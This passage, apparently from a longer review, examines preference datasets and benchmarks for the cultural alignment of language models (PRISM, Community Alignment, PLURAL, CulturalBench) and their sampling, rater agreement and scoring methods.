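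The simulation covers only the United States and the United Kingdom, where the results were similar, because no other country had enough participants. South Africa had the next largest group, with 86 residents. PRISM therefore shows that Americans can choose badly for other Americans, but it does not test how well Americans choose for Nigerians, a situation closer to how companies have collected much of their feedback.

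### What a rating has to do with values

GlobalOpinionQA compares a model's opinions with people's opinions, whereas a PRISM score records how much someone liked a reply. Someone who firmly opposes abortion may give a score of 90 to a reply that sets out both sides, because it is clear and polite. The model has not expressed that person's values or any others. PRISM can reveal cultural skew by showing that some groups are less satisfied than others, but the scores alone can't show which group's values a model is closest to.

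People may not want a model to share their values. In the survey, participants rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as very important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. The average for reflecting their own values was 54, with answers spread widely above and below it. The qualities participants rated as important in the survey also had little relation to those they later said had decided their choices.

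Kirk and colleagues looked for features of the replies that went along with higher or lower scores:

| Feature of the reply | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
| A numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| A question at the end | +2.6 |
| Line breaks | −10.8 |
| A refusal to answer | −9.0 |
| A phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" | −2.3 |

Each figure holds the other features constant. Most of the features concern layout, and a refusal to discuss a subject could annoy people on both sides of it. Together with whether a model named itself or its maker, these features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. The content of a reply could explain much of the rest, as could mood, topic and noise.

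PRISM is also limited by the replies that people could choose from. If all four models give the same carefully neutral answer to a question about divorce, the ratings can't show whether the participant would have preferred a religious answer or a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a later dataset called Community Alignment, reports that four standard training methods using data from PRISM's opening rounds struggled to learn people's preferences along the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. It attributes this to the replies being too similar.

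Participants may also have had motives that the data does not record. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given an offensive model the top score because it was more fun to argue with. Researchers also cannot assume that the values people described in the survey guided their ratings. Partly for this reason, *Drift* (2025), a study of adapting models to individual users, used PRISM only for a qualitative check.

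### How much country and demographics explain

Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which two or more people wrote the same message and received the same reply. The highest and lowest scores for that reply were 35 points apart on average. In 44 other cases, one person saw identical replies to the same message, usually from two models of the same family. Those scores differed by an average of 5.8 points and a median of 1. The disagreement between people is therefore too large to attribute to imprecise use of the slider.

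Much of the variation in ratings can't be about values, however. Eight people typed "hello" and received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" Their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. Differences in values are unlikely to explain such a wide range for a greeting, so people must have been using the slider in very different ways.

One person's scores could also be less consistent than the median of 1 suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored the same reply from the same model 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. The search kept only differences of 15 points or more, so it shows that such differences occur but not how common they are.

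*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much culture explains people's ratings. It reanalyses eight datasets in which people rated how safe or offensive content was, including about 7,500 safety ratings by some 1,300 people from PRISM. It does not analyse the scores used for the rankings and the welfare simulation.

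They started with a statistical model that allows for some raters being stricter than others and some items being worse than others. They then added each rater's age, gender and ethnicity to the model and measured how much this reduced the between-rater variance, which is the variation in strictness from rater to rater. They did the same with cultural zones, the groups of countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe.

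| Between-rater variance explained by | PRISM | D3 | CulturalFrames | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 2.73% | 0.80% | 4.43% | 5.25% |
| Cultural zone | 1.42% | 5.22% | 18.43% | 5.08% |
| Cultural zone, once demographics are in the model | 1.11% | 4.82% | 18.51% | 4.64% |

D3 contains ratings of offensive text, and CulturalFrames contains ratings of stereotypes in generated images. Neither dataset includes ethnicity in a form that Saakyan and colleagues could use, which may be why demographics explain so little in D3.

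In PRISM, both effects were larger than chance alone would readily produce, but age, gender, ethnicity and zone together explained less than 5% of the variation between raters. That figure excludes variation within each person's ratings, so the four factors would explain an even smaller share of all variation in the scores. Knowing that a participant is a woman in her thirties from Latin America helps very little in predicting how strictly she will judge a chatbot.

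The same method found much larger effects in the other datasets, so this result doesn't show that culture hardly matters. D3 had about 4,300 raters, balanced by age and gender within each cultural zone, and around 30 of them judged each item. PRISM's participants all spoke English and worked on the same platform, and nearly half lived in the United States or Britain, so they may well differ less from one another than other people from their countries would. Saakyan and colleagues also assigned people to zones by country of birth where they could, so someone born in India who had lived in London for decades would count as Indian. They argue that residence would be a worse guide, because it can reflect a recent move.

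Each PRISM conversation also has only one rater, the person who took part in it. If participants from one zone gave lower marks for safety, they may have been stricter, or they may have brought up subjects that drew worse replies. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) shows that conversations are linked to participants' backgrounds. Three models were given PRISM conversations and then answered high-stakes questions, such as what salary to ask for. Their answers varied with the participant's background, most of all with region and ethnicity. But these differences between groups were much smaller than the difference between answers given with a conversation and answers given without one.

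For the same reason, PRISM could not contribute to another of Saakyan and colleagues' results. They found that about 10% of the items in most of the datasets would be considered unsafe by raters from only one of the four quarters of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Finding such items requires several people from different quarters to judge the same item.

The PRISM reanalysis and the study by Wightman and colleagues can both be right, because they measured different things in different samples. Wightman and colleagues compared national survey respondents' opinions with the models' answers, and found that a European's country predicted closeness to the models at least as well as 15 social characteristics together. The PRISM reanalysis measured how strictly members of an online panel judged safety. A country's citizens can hold distinctive views on immigration and still agree with foreigners about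 which chatbot replies are dangerous.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) compared PRISM participants' ratings with those of an AI judge, one possible substitute where raters are scarce. Participants scored the replies they chose about 28 points higher than those they rejected, while the judge scored them about 5 points higher. Part of the 28-point gap is built in, because the software treats the highest-rated reply in the opening round as the chosen one. Even so, the judge separated chosen from rejected replies too weakly to replace human raters well.

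PRISM's small national groups have limited how other researchers use it. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country dataset, left PRISM out of a comparison of models adapted to particular countries because it had nine people from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. PRISM is better suited to studying individuals, since it links every rating to a detailed profile, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it to test models fitted to single users. But according to *Drift*, no participant contributed more than 50 usable examples, too few to build a reliable model of one person's preferences.

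## Community Alignment and PLURAL: preference data after PRISM

Kirk and colleagues could recruit few people outside a handful of countries, and the replies their participants rated were often alike. Two later teams dealt with these problems in nearly opposite ways. To build the Community Alignment dataset, researchers mostly at Meta hired thousands of raters in five countries and gave them more varied replies to choose from. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, was first published in July 2025. For *PLURAL* (July 2026), a team at Cornell University used language models to turn existing values-survey answers from people in 20 countries into preference data, without hiring raters to produce it.

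### Why more raters may not help

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the chatbot offers four replies and all are secular, a religious rater still has to pick one and may choose the shortest or the warmest. The data then show a preference for brevity or warmth but nothing about religion. Hiring a thousand more religious raters would not help, because they would see the same four replies.

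The Meta researchers use this example to argue that a wider pool of raters is not enough. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about minority views and recommends that publishers of preference datasets document which answers raters could choose from as well as who the raters were.

The argument matters in practice only if people want different things and models' answers are too similar to show those differences. To find out what people want, the Meta researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States on race too. These were still not probability samples, and YouGov usually recruits from its own online panel, so the survey probably missed people who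 are offline. The survey did not require English, since respondents read everything in their country's language, and half of the Indian sample chose Hindi.

Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Who were the Normans?", and picked the best of four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers chose the other three by hand. For 70% of the requests, those three represented the two ends and the middle of one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map. On the axis from traditional to secular values, a traditional answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, and a person's score was the average of their choices. The axis from survival to self-expression worked the same way.

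People's scores were spread widely around the middle in all five countries but hardly differed between countries, even though the axes come from survey questions that separate countries well. The researchers suspect this is because the requests were mundane, whereas the survey questions are about God and abortion.

The scores leave out every case where someone preferred Llama's default answer. That happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default was usually a second secular or self-expressive option and would have tilted the scores. When they included these choices, the scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular.

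The exclusion leaves very few choices per person. If the two axes had equal numbers of requests, each respondent saw about seven per axis, and roughly three to five of those would remain. Someone who picks three answers at random has a 30% chance of scoring below 0.2 or above 0.8. Much of the spread within countries may therefore be due to chance, and the survey is weaker evidence of lasting differences between people than its size suggests.

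The excluded choices may be better evidence of cultural skew than the scores, since Americans preferred the default answer far more often than Indians did. But random clicking would result in a 25% share, so careless respondents could account for some of India's low share.

To see how alike the models' answers were, the researchers sent the same requests to 21 models, a newer set than the 21 in PRISM, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map, in a region that covered only 41% of people's scores. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-minded answers. The 41% depends on the same exclusion and noisy scores, and models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old. The lack of variety in the answers is harder to dispute. When a model answered the same request four times, at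 least one answer was traditional in only 15% of cases, and at least one was survival-minded in 30%.

### Making the answers differ

Those four answers were drawn independently. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, only about 15% of four-answer sets will contain one (1 − 0.96⁴). Raising that to 60% would take 23 draws, which is more than raters would want to read.

The Meta researchers instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer makes others of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. They asked a model to write all four answers at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-minded one to 53%. When someone wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and were nearly interchangeable.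 When it wrote four together, one suggested working for just five minutes and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

They tested the method on opening messages from PRISM, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. Each message had three alternative sets of answers: four independent draws from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers, or four varied answers that Llama 3.3 had written together. GPT-4o replaced the human raters and always chose the answer closest to one given value, such as traditional values. They then trained Llama models on these choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer to be closer to the given value than the original model's, so 50% means that training did not bring the answers closer to that value.

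The table gives the win rates for the larger of two Llama models after direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

| Value to be learned | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
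| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The researchers tested all 32 combinations of four methods, two models and four values, and the varied answers beat PRISM's original ones in 31. Win rates reached 96% with the varied answers but never exceeded 65% with PRISM's. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, so using many models produced much less variety than asking a single model for varied answers.

GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, which looks circular. The researchers reply that they were testing whether a rater's preferences can be learned from a given set of answers, which makes sense to ask even if the rater is sometimes wrong about what counts as traditional. The reply is convincing on that narrow question, since even a rater who wanted a traditional answer every time could barely have expressed that preference through PRISM. But no people took part in this experiment, so it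 doesn't show how many of PRISM's participants wanted something they were never offered. The researchers also consider their evidence for the remedy weaker than their evidence for the problem, because they tested the remedy on only two axes.

### The people behind Community Alignment

The Community Alignment dataset came from 3,603 people hired by a data-labelling company, not from the YouGov respondents. Of these, 1,192 were in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. The company paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They worked in two waves, in April and May and then in September and October 2025, and made 233,319 comparisons, each a choice of one answer out of four. About two-thirds of the comparisons were in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest were in English.

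In the first round of each conversation, three of the four answers were varied and the other was Llama's default. In later rounds, all four were varied. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can study disagreement about the same answers, which PRISM rarely allows.

The researchers asked the company to match each country's users of generative AI, a narrower target than its population. Even so, the Indian group was 69% male and 74% under 35. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In each country, between 74% and 82% of annotators had completed post-secondary education. Everyone, including those who rated answers in Hindi, had to know some English to read the instructions and to explain their choices so that the company could check them.

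A second wave of recruitment aimed at under-represented groups helped somewhat. The researchers also selected a subset of 2,215 people whose makeup by age, gender and ethnicity was within 5 percentage points of the targets, or 10 for older people in France and Italy. They could not balance the subset by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative. The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* therefore has a much broader sample than the dataset, but only the dataset has enough data per person to train models on individual preferences.

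### How PLURAL turns survey answers into preferences

The Cornell team started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines World Values Survey data with those of its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. The countries span the eight zones of the Inglehart-Welzel map:

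- Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe
- Czechia and Portugal
- China and Japan
- Canada, New Zealand and the United States
- Brazil and Venezuela
- Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Russia
- Germany, Iceland and Sweden
- India and Malaysia

Even with this spread, the list contains no Arab country and only one in sub-Saharan Africa.

The team sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that ask what people ought to do or pursue, such as whether children should learn obedience. They dropped questions about personal practice or the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair. For each person and each group of questions, they then generated data in two stages:

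1. A language model receives the person's demographic profile, the questions and the person's answers. It writes five dilemmas that this person might bring to a chatbot, each with a short answer that fits the person's values and one that goes against them.
2. A model expands both answers into full replies without changing their position.

One profile belongs to a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The model generated a question in which she asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety at her factory, and the "preferred" reply advised her to report the danger through official channels instead. The real woman answered the survey but never saw this question or either reply, and a model inferred her view of strikes from her survey answers.

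The team reports roughly 500,000 preference pairs, all in English, although 2,000 people in each of 41 groups, with five dilemmas per person, would give 410,000. They checked 50 pairs by hand and found that 98% reflected the person's survey answers. They also noticed a few mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using their original survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated replies, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that much of the national pattern survived, but the profiles named each person's country, so some of that pattern may come from the models' existing associations with nationalities such as Brazilian or Japanese. The team tried to cancel out such effects by using only the difference between each person's preferred and dispreferred replies.

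### What training on PLURAL changed

The Cornell team trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They gave each version 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study that surveyed over 17,300 middle managers. GLOBE scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as competitiveness and deference to power. A language model scored each version's answers from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The error is the average gap between a version's scores and its country's GLOBE scores.

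Training reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. In a test for India with about 5,000 training pairs, data based on real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for data based on invented Indian personas. This is the paper's best evidence that the survey answers add information about India that the models lack. For two models from another family, tested only for Brazil, the error fell by just 6% or 7%.

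The five trained models also ended up much alike. The real profiles of two countries differ by 0.494 points per dimension on average, while two of the trained models differ by only 0.089. For India, the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943. A model 0.089 points away from the Indian one would have an error of at most 1.032 for India, so a model trained for Brazil or Japan would probably have produced most of the same improvement. Much of the gain seems to come from a shift that all five models share, and less of it from anything specific to each country. The team acknowledges the loss of variety and attributes it more to the training method than to the data, because a different method preserved 30% of the difference between countries instead of 18%.

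### Typical of the country, or preferred by the person

The team also recruited 176 human evaluators through Prolific: 68 from India, 75 from Brazil and 33 from Japan. Prolific did not have enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, so the team used only the automatic test for those two countries' models. Generating data avoids the shortage of raters when building a dataset, but not when people have to check the result.

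Each evaluator saw ten dilemmas, each with one answer from a PLURAL-trained model and one from a rival model, and said which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The figures below are the estimated chances that they picked the PLURAL-trained model's answer.

| Rival model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
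| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

Both Brazilian figures and the overall 57% are too close to 50% to rule out chance. The dilemmas were also the 36 on which the two models' scores differed most, which makes differences easier to see but means the percentages don't describe ordinary conversations.

Evaluators also said which answer was closer to their own values, but the team did not report the results. The team argues that a small online sample cannot show what a nation's people value, but that its members can describe what is common around them. It also cites social scientists who treat culture as a tendency of a population that any individual may not share. In the survey, the team reminded evaluators that their country's values might not match their own. One Japanese evaluator, explaining their choices, wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony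 but that they cared more about individual expression.

Asking evaluators which answer is typical reduces the influence of their own opinions, but the results then depend more on their beliefs about other people, which may be wrong. Suppose 60% of a country's adults think that mothers should be free to take paid work, but most of them believe that their neighbours disagree. Evaluators would then call the disapproving answer typical, although most people would prefer the other one. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 53 were men and 52 were under 30, and their idea of Indian values may differ from that of older women. The team accepts that its question reduces this bias but does not remove it.

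A judgement of typicality also reflects cultural knowledge more than cultural values. It can show that a model sounds Indian to young Indians, but not that they would want its advice. The unreported answers about personal values would have been a useful first check, even from a sample this small.

### Few countries in depth, or many from existing data

| | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|
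| Countries | 5 | 20 |
| People per country | 505 to 1,192 | 100 |
| Where they came from | A data-labelling company | National survey samples |
| What they did | Chose between a model's answers | Answered a values survey |
| Who decided which answer was better | The annotator | A language model, based on the survey answers |
| Languages | Five | English only |

Community Alignment has narrow coverage, as the Meta researchers concede. The Cornell team adds that the dataset's annotators mostly judged general-purpose answers, so their choices reveal little about underlying values. The Meta researchers had a reasonable case for asking about chatbot answers directly, because nobody knows how attitudes in a social survey translate into preferences about those answers. The axes that separate countries in surveys did not separate them in these preferences. If that holds for most of what people ask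 chatbots, training on PLURAL teaches models to express national differences that users may rarely care about. But PLURAL's dilemmas concern family duty, military service and strikes, and people from different countries may well want different advice on those subjects.

PLURAL's success against Community Alignment doesn't settle this. A model does better on both the GLOBE scores and the question about typicality if it resembles a national average. Community Alignment instructed its annotators to rely only on their personal opinion and didn't ask them to represent their country.

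Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, object to both kinds of data. They argue that people may prefer an answer for its fluency or style, and that model-generated data based on value profiles reflect the models' simulations and may repeat their stereotypes. For their own dataset, Re³Culture, they recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in values questionnaires and stated which values should take priority in specific situations. The questionnaires predicted those priorities poorly. This is a serious problem for PLURAL, where a model has to infer from a questionnaire what someone would want in a dilemma. The Cornell team's check of 50 examples doesn't resolve this problem, because it compared the generated replies with the survey answers and not with what the respondents would have said.

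Yao and colleagues don't show how often culture matters in everyday use, though, because their participants answered only questions they had rated as culturally important, distinctive and realistic. The Meta survey used requests that anyone might make, so the two studies probably mark opposite ends of the range for how often culture matters.

PLURAL is also open to a moral objection. If a survey respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies that argue for that view. The Cornell team answers that it set out to record values as people reported them, and leaves others to decide which ones a model should express. The team saw this conflict in its own results, where training hardly changed how closely the models matched each country on gender equality, perhaps because Llama's safety training counteracted it.

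## CulturalBench: questions written to defeat a model

CulturalBench is an English-language quiz about customs in 45 countries and regions. One question asks how diners in Hong Kong signal that they want more water in their teapot, and another asks when guests should arrive at a birthday party in Peru. The quiz tests cultural knowledge, so each question has at least one gold answer, which the benchmark counts as correct.

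CulturalBench was designed as a harder test because the best models had already scored between 81% and 93% on four earlier ones. One of the four was BLEnD, which is built from people's short answers about everyday life. People wrote CulturalBench's questions while a language model tried to answer them, and kept rewriting the questions to make the model fail. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) kept 1,227 of their 2,486 initial questions. For the larger version that appeared at a conference a year later, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept 1,696 of more than 3,000.

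### How people wrote the questions

The writing and checking went as follows:

1. A writer describes a custom they know from their own life, for example that Singaporeans reserve seats with packets of tissues.
2. An AI helper turns the description into a question with four options, which the writer can edit.
3. A second model, called the verifier, picks an option and reports how confident it is.
4. The writer revises the question and tries again. The software suggests tactics such as adding a "not" or swapping in a synonym.
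5. The researchers remove questions that are not about a particular country or region, and five people from the place in question check each of the others.

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first tried this in *CulturalTeaming*, with one-hour workshops for 45 students from a university course on language technology. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the verifier because it was cheap and fast. A randomly chosen group of writers got drafts and hints from a language model, and the rest wrote and revised alone. The two groups produced 252 questions, about a third of them on Chinese culture.

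The revisions made the questions harder, including for models that the writers weren't testing against. On questions written without AI help, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 37.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 60.9% to 50% for the stronger GPT-4 Turbo by the tenth revision. On all 252 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 39.7% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.2%.

Some of the added difficulty has little to do with culture. On a pilot question about etiquette at company dinners in South Korea, most models chose the option about holding your glass with both hands while someone younger fills it. That option is wrong only because the custom applies when the other person is older. A model could have learned the custom and still overlook the switched word. Chiu and colleagues found that the hardest questions tended to need more reasoning, because of their structure or wrong options that were nearly right. A low score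 on such questions can result from a lack of cultural knowledge or from misreading the options.

### Which model the questions were written against

The choice of verifier affects which gaps in knowledge the test covers. If a writer thinks of ten customs and the verifier answers correctly about eight of them, the writer will put most effort into the other two, or into disguising the eight. A score of 60% on the finished test therefore doesn't mean that a model would be right about 60% of what people in a country know. The method also puts the verifier at a disadvantage against other models, because the writers searched only for the verifier's mistakes.

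Chiu and colleagues name the verifier only for the pilot, where it was GPT-3.5 Turbo. If they used it again, the finished benchmark was much easier for it than the pilot. On the 2024 multiple-choice version, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 59% and 88%, depending on the region. Some writers may have given up before they found a question the verifier got wrong. The checking stage may also have removed many of the questions it did get wrong, because a model can easily "fail" a question whose answer is doubtful. The gold answers come from the checkers' votes, so a verifier answer that differed from the writer's may have turned out to be right.

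Writing questions to defeat one weak model also limits how long a test stays difficult. Chiu and colleagues recommend choosing the verifier at random from several models, including stronger ones, if the aim is to challenge the best systems. *CulturALL* (2026) filters its questions after they are written. It tested 15 combinations of models and settings and dropped every question that all 15 got right. Of the 2,610 questions left, 1,440 had defeated at least 11 of the 15. This spreads the disadvantage over many models, but the scores still come from questions selected for difficulty.

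### Who checked the answers

The checkers came from Prolific and had to be nationals of the country who had spent most of their time there before they turned 18. This is a reasonable way to find people who grew up in a culture, but it does not require them to live there now. A Nigerian who left Lagos at 18 and has lived in London for thirty years qualifies, although weddings and workplaces in Lagos may have changed a great deal since. The rule also excludes long-term residents who arrived as adults, such as someone who moved to Lagos from abroad at 20 and stayed for thirty years. Kirk and colleagues also used Prolific for PRISM, but they screened for people who still lived in their country of birth.

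The checkers also had to be able to answer questions in English on a website. In the African and Middle Eastern groups, a little over half were under 30 and almost half were students, compared with 29% and 10% in the North American group. Prolific had so few people from places such as Bangladesh that recruiting more than five per question was impractical.

Each checker could vote for more than one option, say that they didn't know, or say that the question had no answer. A question stayed in the benchmark if at least four of the five checkers voted for the same option. In the 2024 version, this rule removed about half of the questions.

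### What the agreement rule removes

Suppose a share p of potential recruits would vote for an answer. The chance that all five checkers vote for it is p⁵, and the chance that exactly four do is 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p). The answer's chance of passing is the sum of these.

| Share who would vote for the answer | Chance that at least four of five do | Average agreement among the five, if the answer passes |
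|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.92 | 93% |
| 70% | 0.53 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.19 | 83% |
| 30% | 0.03 | 82% |

An answer that nearly everyone in a country agrees with usually passes, while one that only half the country agrees with passes less than one time in five. If writers had proposed equal numbers of answers with 90%, 70% and 50% agreement, the 90% group would make up 56% of the answers that passed and the 50% group only 11%. CulturalBench is therefore weighted towards things that people in a country agree on, such as when Muslims in Pakistan hold their weekly communal prayers. It tends to omit contested practices, including many that would reveal something about values, such as who should look after an ageing parent.

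Little-known customs drop out for the same reason. If 60% of a country has heard of a custom and everyone else answers "I don't have knowledge", a question about it passes only 34% of the time. Chiu and colleagues noticed this with questions about Wales, which people from England could not answer. They had people from the group concerned recheck such questions, but Prolific let them select such groups only in the United States and the United Kingdom. A custom found in one Indian state therefore had to be familiar to four of five checkers from anywhere in India.

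Passing also depends partly on luck. If two separate groups of five checked an answer that 70% of people would vote for, they would reach different verdicts about half the time. Five people per question are enough to identify strong agreement fairly well, but too few to distinguish an answer that 80% of people accept from one that 60% accept. A dataset like GlobalOpinionQA would record those percentages, while CulturalBench records both answers as right if they pass.

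### The Easy and Hard versions

CulturalBench uses the same questions in two tests. CulturalBench-Easy is multiple choice, where random guessing scores 25%. In CulturalBench-Hard, the model sees the four options one at a time and judges each true or false. It gets credit for a question only if all four judgments are correct, which would happen 6.25% of the time with random guessing. A model that always answered "false" would score zero, even though it would be right about three of the four options on most questions.

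Chiu and colleagues suspected that models could do well on the Easy version by guessing. To test this, they ignored the questions and converted each country's name and each answer option into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Picking the option whose embedding was most similar to that of the country's name got 40.4% of the questions right.

The clue is obvious in some questions. In one about what South Africans like to do to relax in both summer and winter, the options are "Going for a braai", "Hosting a backyard barbecue", "Heading to a beach bonfire" and "Camping". *Braai* is the South African word for a barbecue, so anyone who recognises it can pick that option without knowing how South Africans relax, or even reading the question.

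The experiment shows that the clue exists, but not that models rely on it. The clue also can't explain most of a good score. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.8% on the Easy version. To reach that score, a model would have to answer about 81% of the questions correctly without the clue, assuming the clue works as well on the remaining questions as it does overall. GPT-4o scored only 61.5% on the Hard version, so something other than the clue must account for much of the drop.

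All-or-nothing marking is probably part of the reason scores on the Hard version look worse than those on ordinary tests. A model that judges 89% of options correctly, with its errors scattered at random, will get all four right on only 63% of questions (0.89⁴). GPT-4o's score could therefore mean that it judged nearly nine in ten options correctly, although always answering "false" would already get about three in four right. The Hard version is still better at exposing a model that picks the most plausible option without knowing whether it is true.

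Negated questions add a further difficulty and can confuse people as well as models. One question asks what is *not* a common way for Moroccans to show respect to their grandparents, and one option is to hug them. If hugging is common, the correct answer on the Hard version is "false", because it is false that hugging is not common.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu, 2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. The study used multiple-choice questions and also had people rate the models' answers for qualities such as accuracy and richness of detail. It reached a similar conclusion about multiple choice, that it can make pattern-matching look like understanding, and concluded that human ratings should be the standard. Human ratings avoid clues in the options, but they cost more and again raise the question of who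 the raters are.

### Scores from 2024 and 2025

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,227 | 1,696 |
| Leading OpenAI model, Easy | 88.8% (GPT-4o) | 89.6% (o1) |
| Same model, Hard | 61.5% | about 61% |
| People | 92.4% (Easy), 92.6% (Hard) | 92.4% |
| Models on Hard, questions with one right answer | 43.4% | 49.6% |
| Models on Hard, questions with several | 25.2% | 20.9% |
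| Models on Hard, North America | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| Models on Hard, Middle East | 33.6% | 37.8% |

The last four rows are averages over many models, several of them small. Larger models usually did better. On the Hard version in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, scored 25.3%, 34.5% and 52.9%. Some answers marked wrong were refusals or failures to follow the format. Chiu and colleagues cut off each reply after two tokens (short pieces of text), so a reply that began "This question" counted as a mistake.

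### What the human score means

The best models scored about 3 percentage points below people on the Easy version and about 31 points below them on the Hard version. Chiu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the human scores. The only people they describe answering the questions are the checkers, whose votes also decided the gold answers. If the human score is how often these checkers agreed with the majority, it is weak evidence of how well a new group of people would do.

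The agreement rule would then guarantee a high score, because every answer that passes has the support of at least 80% of its checkers. The average would be 92.4% if all five checkers agreed on 62% of the questions and four of five agreed on the rest. Such a score can overstate how widely people agree, as the last column of the table on the agreement rule shows. If 70% of people would vote for an answer and it passes, an average of 86% of its five checkers voted for it, but only 70% of new people would.

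The human score on the Hard version is also odd because it is slightly higher than on the Easy version, even though the marking is much stricter. One possible explanation is that people's answers were scored option by option, while a model had to get all four options right to pass a question. If people were right about 92.6% of individual options, with errors scattered at random, they would pass only 74% of questions under the rule for models. The gap to GPT-4o would then be about 12 points instead of 31. This explanation is a guess, but it shows how much the gap could depend on the scoring method.

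Even a carefully measured human score would come from people answering about their own country, while a model has to answer for all 45. Hardly anyone could do well on customs in Peru, Nepal and Zimbabwe. The human score is most fairly used to check that the questions have answers that locals recognise. A better comparison would require testing new people from each country who had no part in choosing the gold answers, and marking people and models the same way.

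### Questions with several right answers

CulturalBench accepts every option that gets at least four votes, so a question can have several right answers. People in China, for example, usually eat with chopsticks but also use spoons. In the 2024 version, 86 questions had more than one right answer. GPT-4o scored 19.8 points lower on these than on the others, while people's scores differed by only 2.2 points. In the 2025 version, models scored 20.9% on questions with several right answers and 49.6% on those with one. Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that models settle on a single, most typical answer.

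Some drop would occur even without such a habit. Suppose a model accepts 70% of right answers and rejects 92% of wrong ones, whatever the kind of question. It would pass 55% of questions with one right answer (0.7 × 0.92³) but only 41% of those with two (0.7² × 0.92²). Any model that is worse at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones would show a similar drop.

The drop in the 2025 results is probably too large for this to be the whole explanation. If every multiple-answer question had exactly two right answers, and models recognised each as reliably as they do the answer to a single-answer question, their score of 49.6% on single-answer questions would imply at least 25% on multiple-answer ones. They scored 20.9%. The score could fall that low with three right answers per question, so the number of right answers matters. The most natural reading, though, is that models tend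 to reject the second custom, such as the spoon used alongside chopsticks. A chatbot that did this would describe a culture by its stereotype, even if everything it said were true.

One weakness of the marking is that a model can lose marks for knowing about the variety within a country. An option with three votes out of five counts as false whenever another option gets four. An answer that 60% of people accept will fall short of four votes about two-thirds of the time, so the Hard version often requires models to reject answers that most people in the country consider right.

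### Differences between regions

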